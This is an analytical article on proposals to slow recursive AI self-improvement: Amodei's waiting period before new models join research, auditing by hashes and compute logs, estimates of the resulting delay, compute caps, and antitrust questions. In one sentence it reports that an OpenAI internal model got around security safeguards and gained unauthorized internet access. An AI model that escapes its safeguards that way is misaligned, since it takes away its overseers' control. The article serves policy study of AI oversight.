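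These thresholds describe the research loop itself, so a more efficient training method can't make them obsolete. But they are hard to measure, and each company decides for itself whether it has crossed its own. METR's range for Anthropic's speedup, 1.3 to 3, extends above and below Anthropic's threshold and is well below OpenAI's factor of five, though the two companies use different baselines. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially". On November 29 it credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

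Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily slow anything down. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in October, when it wrote that policies against deploying dangerous models might also need to address the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the subject by that date.

### Amodei's speed limit

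In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown, arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to work on alignment. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

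The speed limit would bar a company from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could lengthen this wait substantially. Amodei says that using AI to improve AI ranges from tuning the arithmetic on a chip to building a successor that no human understands. He presents the wait as a principled way to draw a line somewhere in between.

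Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait before using new models in research, as an experiment. The wait applies to each model that advances the frontier, but the company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

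Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to that work, including several who led its capabilities work, Constantin reports. Amodei stresses that no incident prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, began its September pause because one of its internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

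To check that companies keep such promises, Amodei wants every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, who verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this in September and plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

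In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's experience supports this objection, since Anthropic could redact much of the evidence. Amodei's November proposal partly answers it, because the evaluators would be required by law and the government could block a model's release as well as its training or use inside the company.

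### Writing the wait into a rule

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves a loophole, because a company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, and never have to wait. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) closes it by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait.

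Under annawang's version, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training and sends an auditor the copy's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact parameters. The developer can use that copy only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named copy early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

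Training can continue during the wait. annawang considered stopping training too, but thought this would encourage developers to submit fewer copies for testing. It would also let better algorithms accumulate unused, as a limit on loss would.

A hash proves which model the company submitted, but not what the company did with it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that an auditor can verify a delay on internal use only with reliable accounts of the company's compute. Otherwise the company could run the new model on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including who started it and which model it ran, and publish audited totals about every two weeks. An auditor could search the same logs for jobs that used a model for research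 before its delay ended.

### How much time a wait buys

Suppose a company takes T days to get from one generation of models to the next, and each new model must wait w days before it can start work on its successor. The company then completes 365 ÷ (T + w) generations a year instead of 365 ÷ T. The wait multiplies the number of generations by

T ÷ (T + w)

| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
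|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 90 days | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 30 days | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The wait has more effect as the cycle gets faster. However short T becomes, a wait of w days limits the company to 365 ÷ w generations a year, which is 26 with a 14-day wait and 6 with a 60-day wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away, and the comparison fits this simple case.

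But the formula assumes that research stops during the wait, when in fact the company can carry on with its previous model. Let s be the speed of research with the previous model, as a fraction of the speed with the new one. During the wait the company makes as much progress as the new model would have made in s × w days, so the cycle lengthens to

T + (1 − s)w

If s is 0.8, a 60-day wait lengthens a 90-day cycle to 102 days. The company then completes 88% as many generations as it would without the wait, compared with 60% under the simple formula. If cycles become so short that the previous model can finish the successor before the wait ends, the maximum of 365 ÷ w no longer holds either.

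The simple formula overstates the effect in other ways too. The wait applies only to models, so a company that discovered a cheaper way to run AI could immediately use it to run more copies of an older model. Some of the wait would also overlap with testing the company would have done anyway.

It can also understate the effect. Using today's T underestimates how much the same wait will slow research once cycles are shorter. When progress is fast, a 60-day-old model is further behind the newest one, so s falls and the wait slows research more. Delays can also compound, because a late generation starts speeding up work on the next one later. Testing during the wait might uncover a problem that leads the company to hold the model back longer.

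In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is only two to three times the length of a single wait, however many generations it takes. Their explanation, which also applies to the formula with s, is that research continues with a model that is only slightly behind.

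Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reports similar results from the group's modeling in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
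|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week delay in pretraining at only two or three days, although he thinks the model makes this slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right. The delay might set Anthropic back somewhat against its competitors, but its researchers keep finding better methods during it, so the model that starts training in January will be better than the one that would have started in November.

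### Häggström's objection and the alternatives

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to

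6 × 14 = 84 days

That assumes no progress during the waits, which Häggström knows is a generous assumption. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half as long.

Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei would like a longer wait but won't adopt one unless his competitors do too. But Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against this position shortly before.

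Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes AI can be built safely. He also says that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Lifland, who wants a pause, calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practicing the technique. That seems a fair defense of the wait as an experiment, but the wait is a very weak safety measure. Even the legal version falls short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, since Gould and Bostock estimate that 60 days would add about four months.

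The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of a cap on research compute, which Stein-Perlman prefers to such delays. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that devotes 64% of its compute to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. That is about three times the delay Gould and Bostock found for the 60-day wait, though the cap would also be a much more drastic change for the company.

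Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has argued that blocking the internal use of new models is preferable to a cap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) reply that caps are about as good as delays or slightly better, though they say they could easily change their minds. Ideally, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has longer-term benefits. If one is much easier to achieve politically, they would push for that one.

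Another reason to combine a cap with a wait is that they work best in opposite cases. A cap is most effective if AI labor can't replace experiments. If it can, better AI researchers matter more, so a wait is most effective. A government that used both would depend less on guessing correctly which case holds.

### Whether companies may agree on limits

A company can impose a wait on itself without breaking competition law, but agreeing on one with competitors is riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, which courts often treat as illegal without asking whether it had good effects.

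A safety motive may not help much in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Companies have more freedom to develop technical safety standards together, so an agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than an agreement on when to resume training.

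On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Parekh notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours.

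The subscribers will have to show more than similar statements. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and companies can act alike without making one. Anthropic and OpenAI have also slowed down at different times and in different ways. Asking Congress for a law is generally protected, even when competitors do it together. Pachocki's common limits would be harder to defend because companies would commit to each other not to train beyond a certain point.

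Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what the government is likely to prosecute, but they could still face private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

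An existing law, the Defense Production Act, would offer more protection. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic so that competitors could coordinate medical supplies. For AI companies, the government would have to sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings, so the companies couldn't set the terms alone.

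*Coordinated Pausing* also identified antitrust law as a major obstacle, and one of the four versions it describes avoids this problem by legally requiring the tests and pauses. Likewise, if Congress required every frontier developer to observe Amodei's 60-day wait, the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves.
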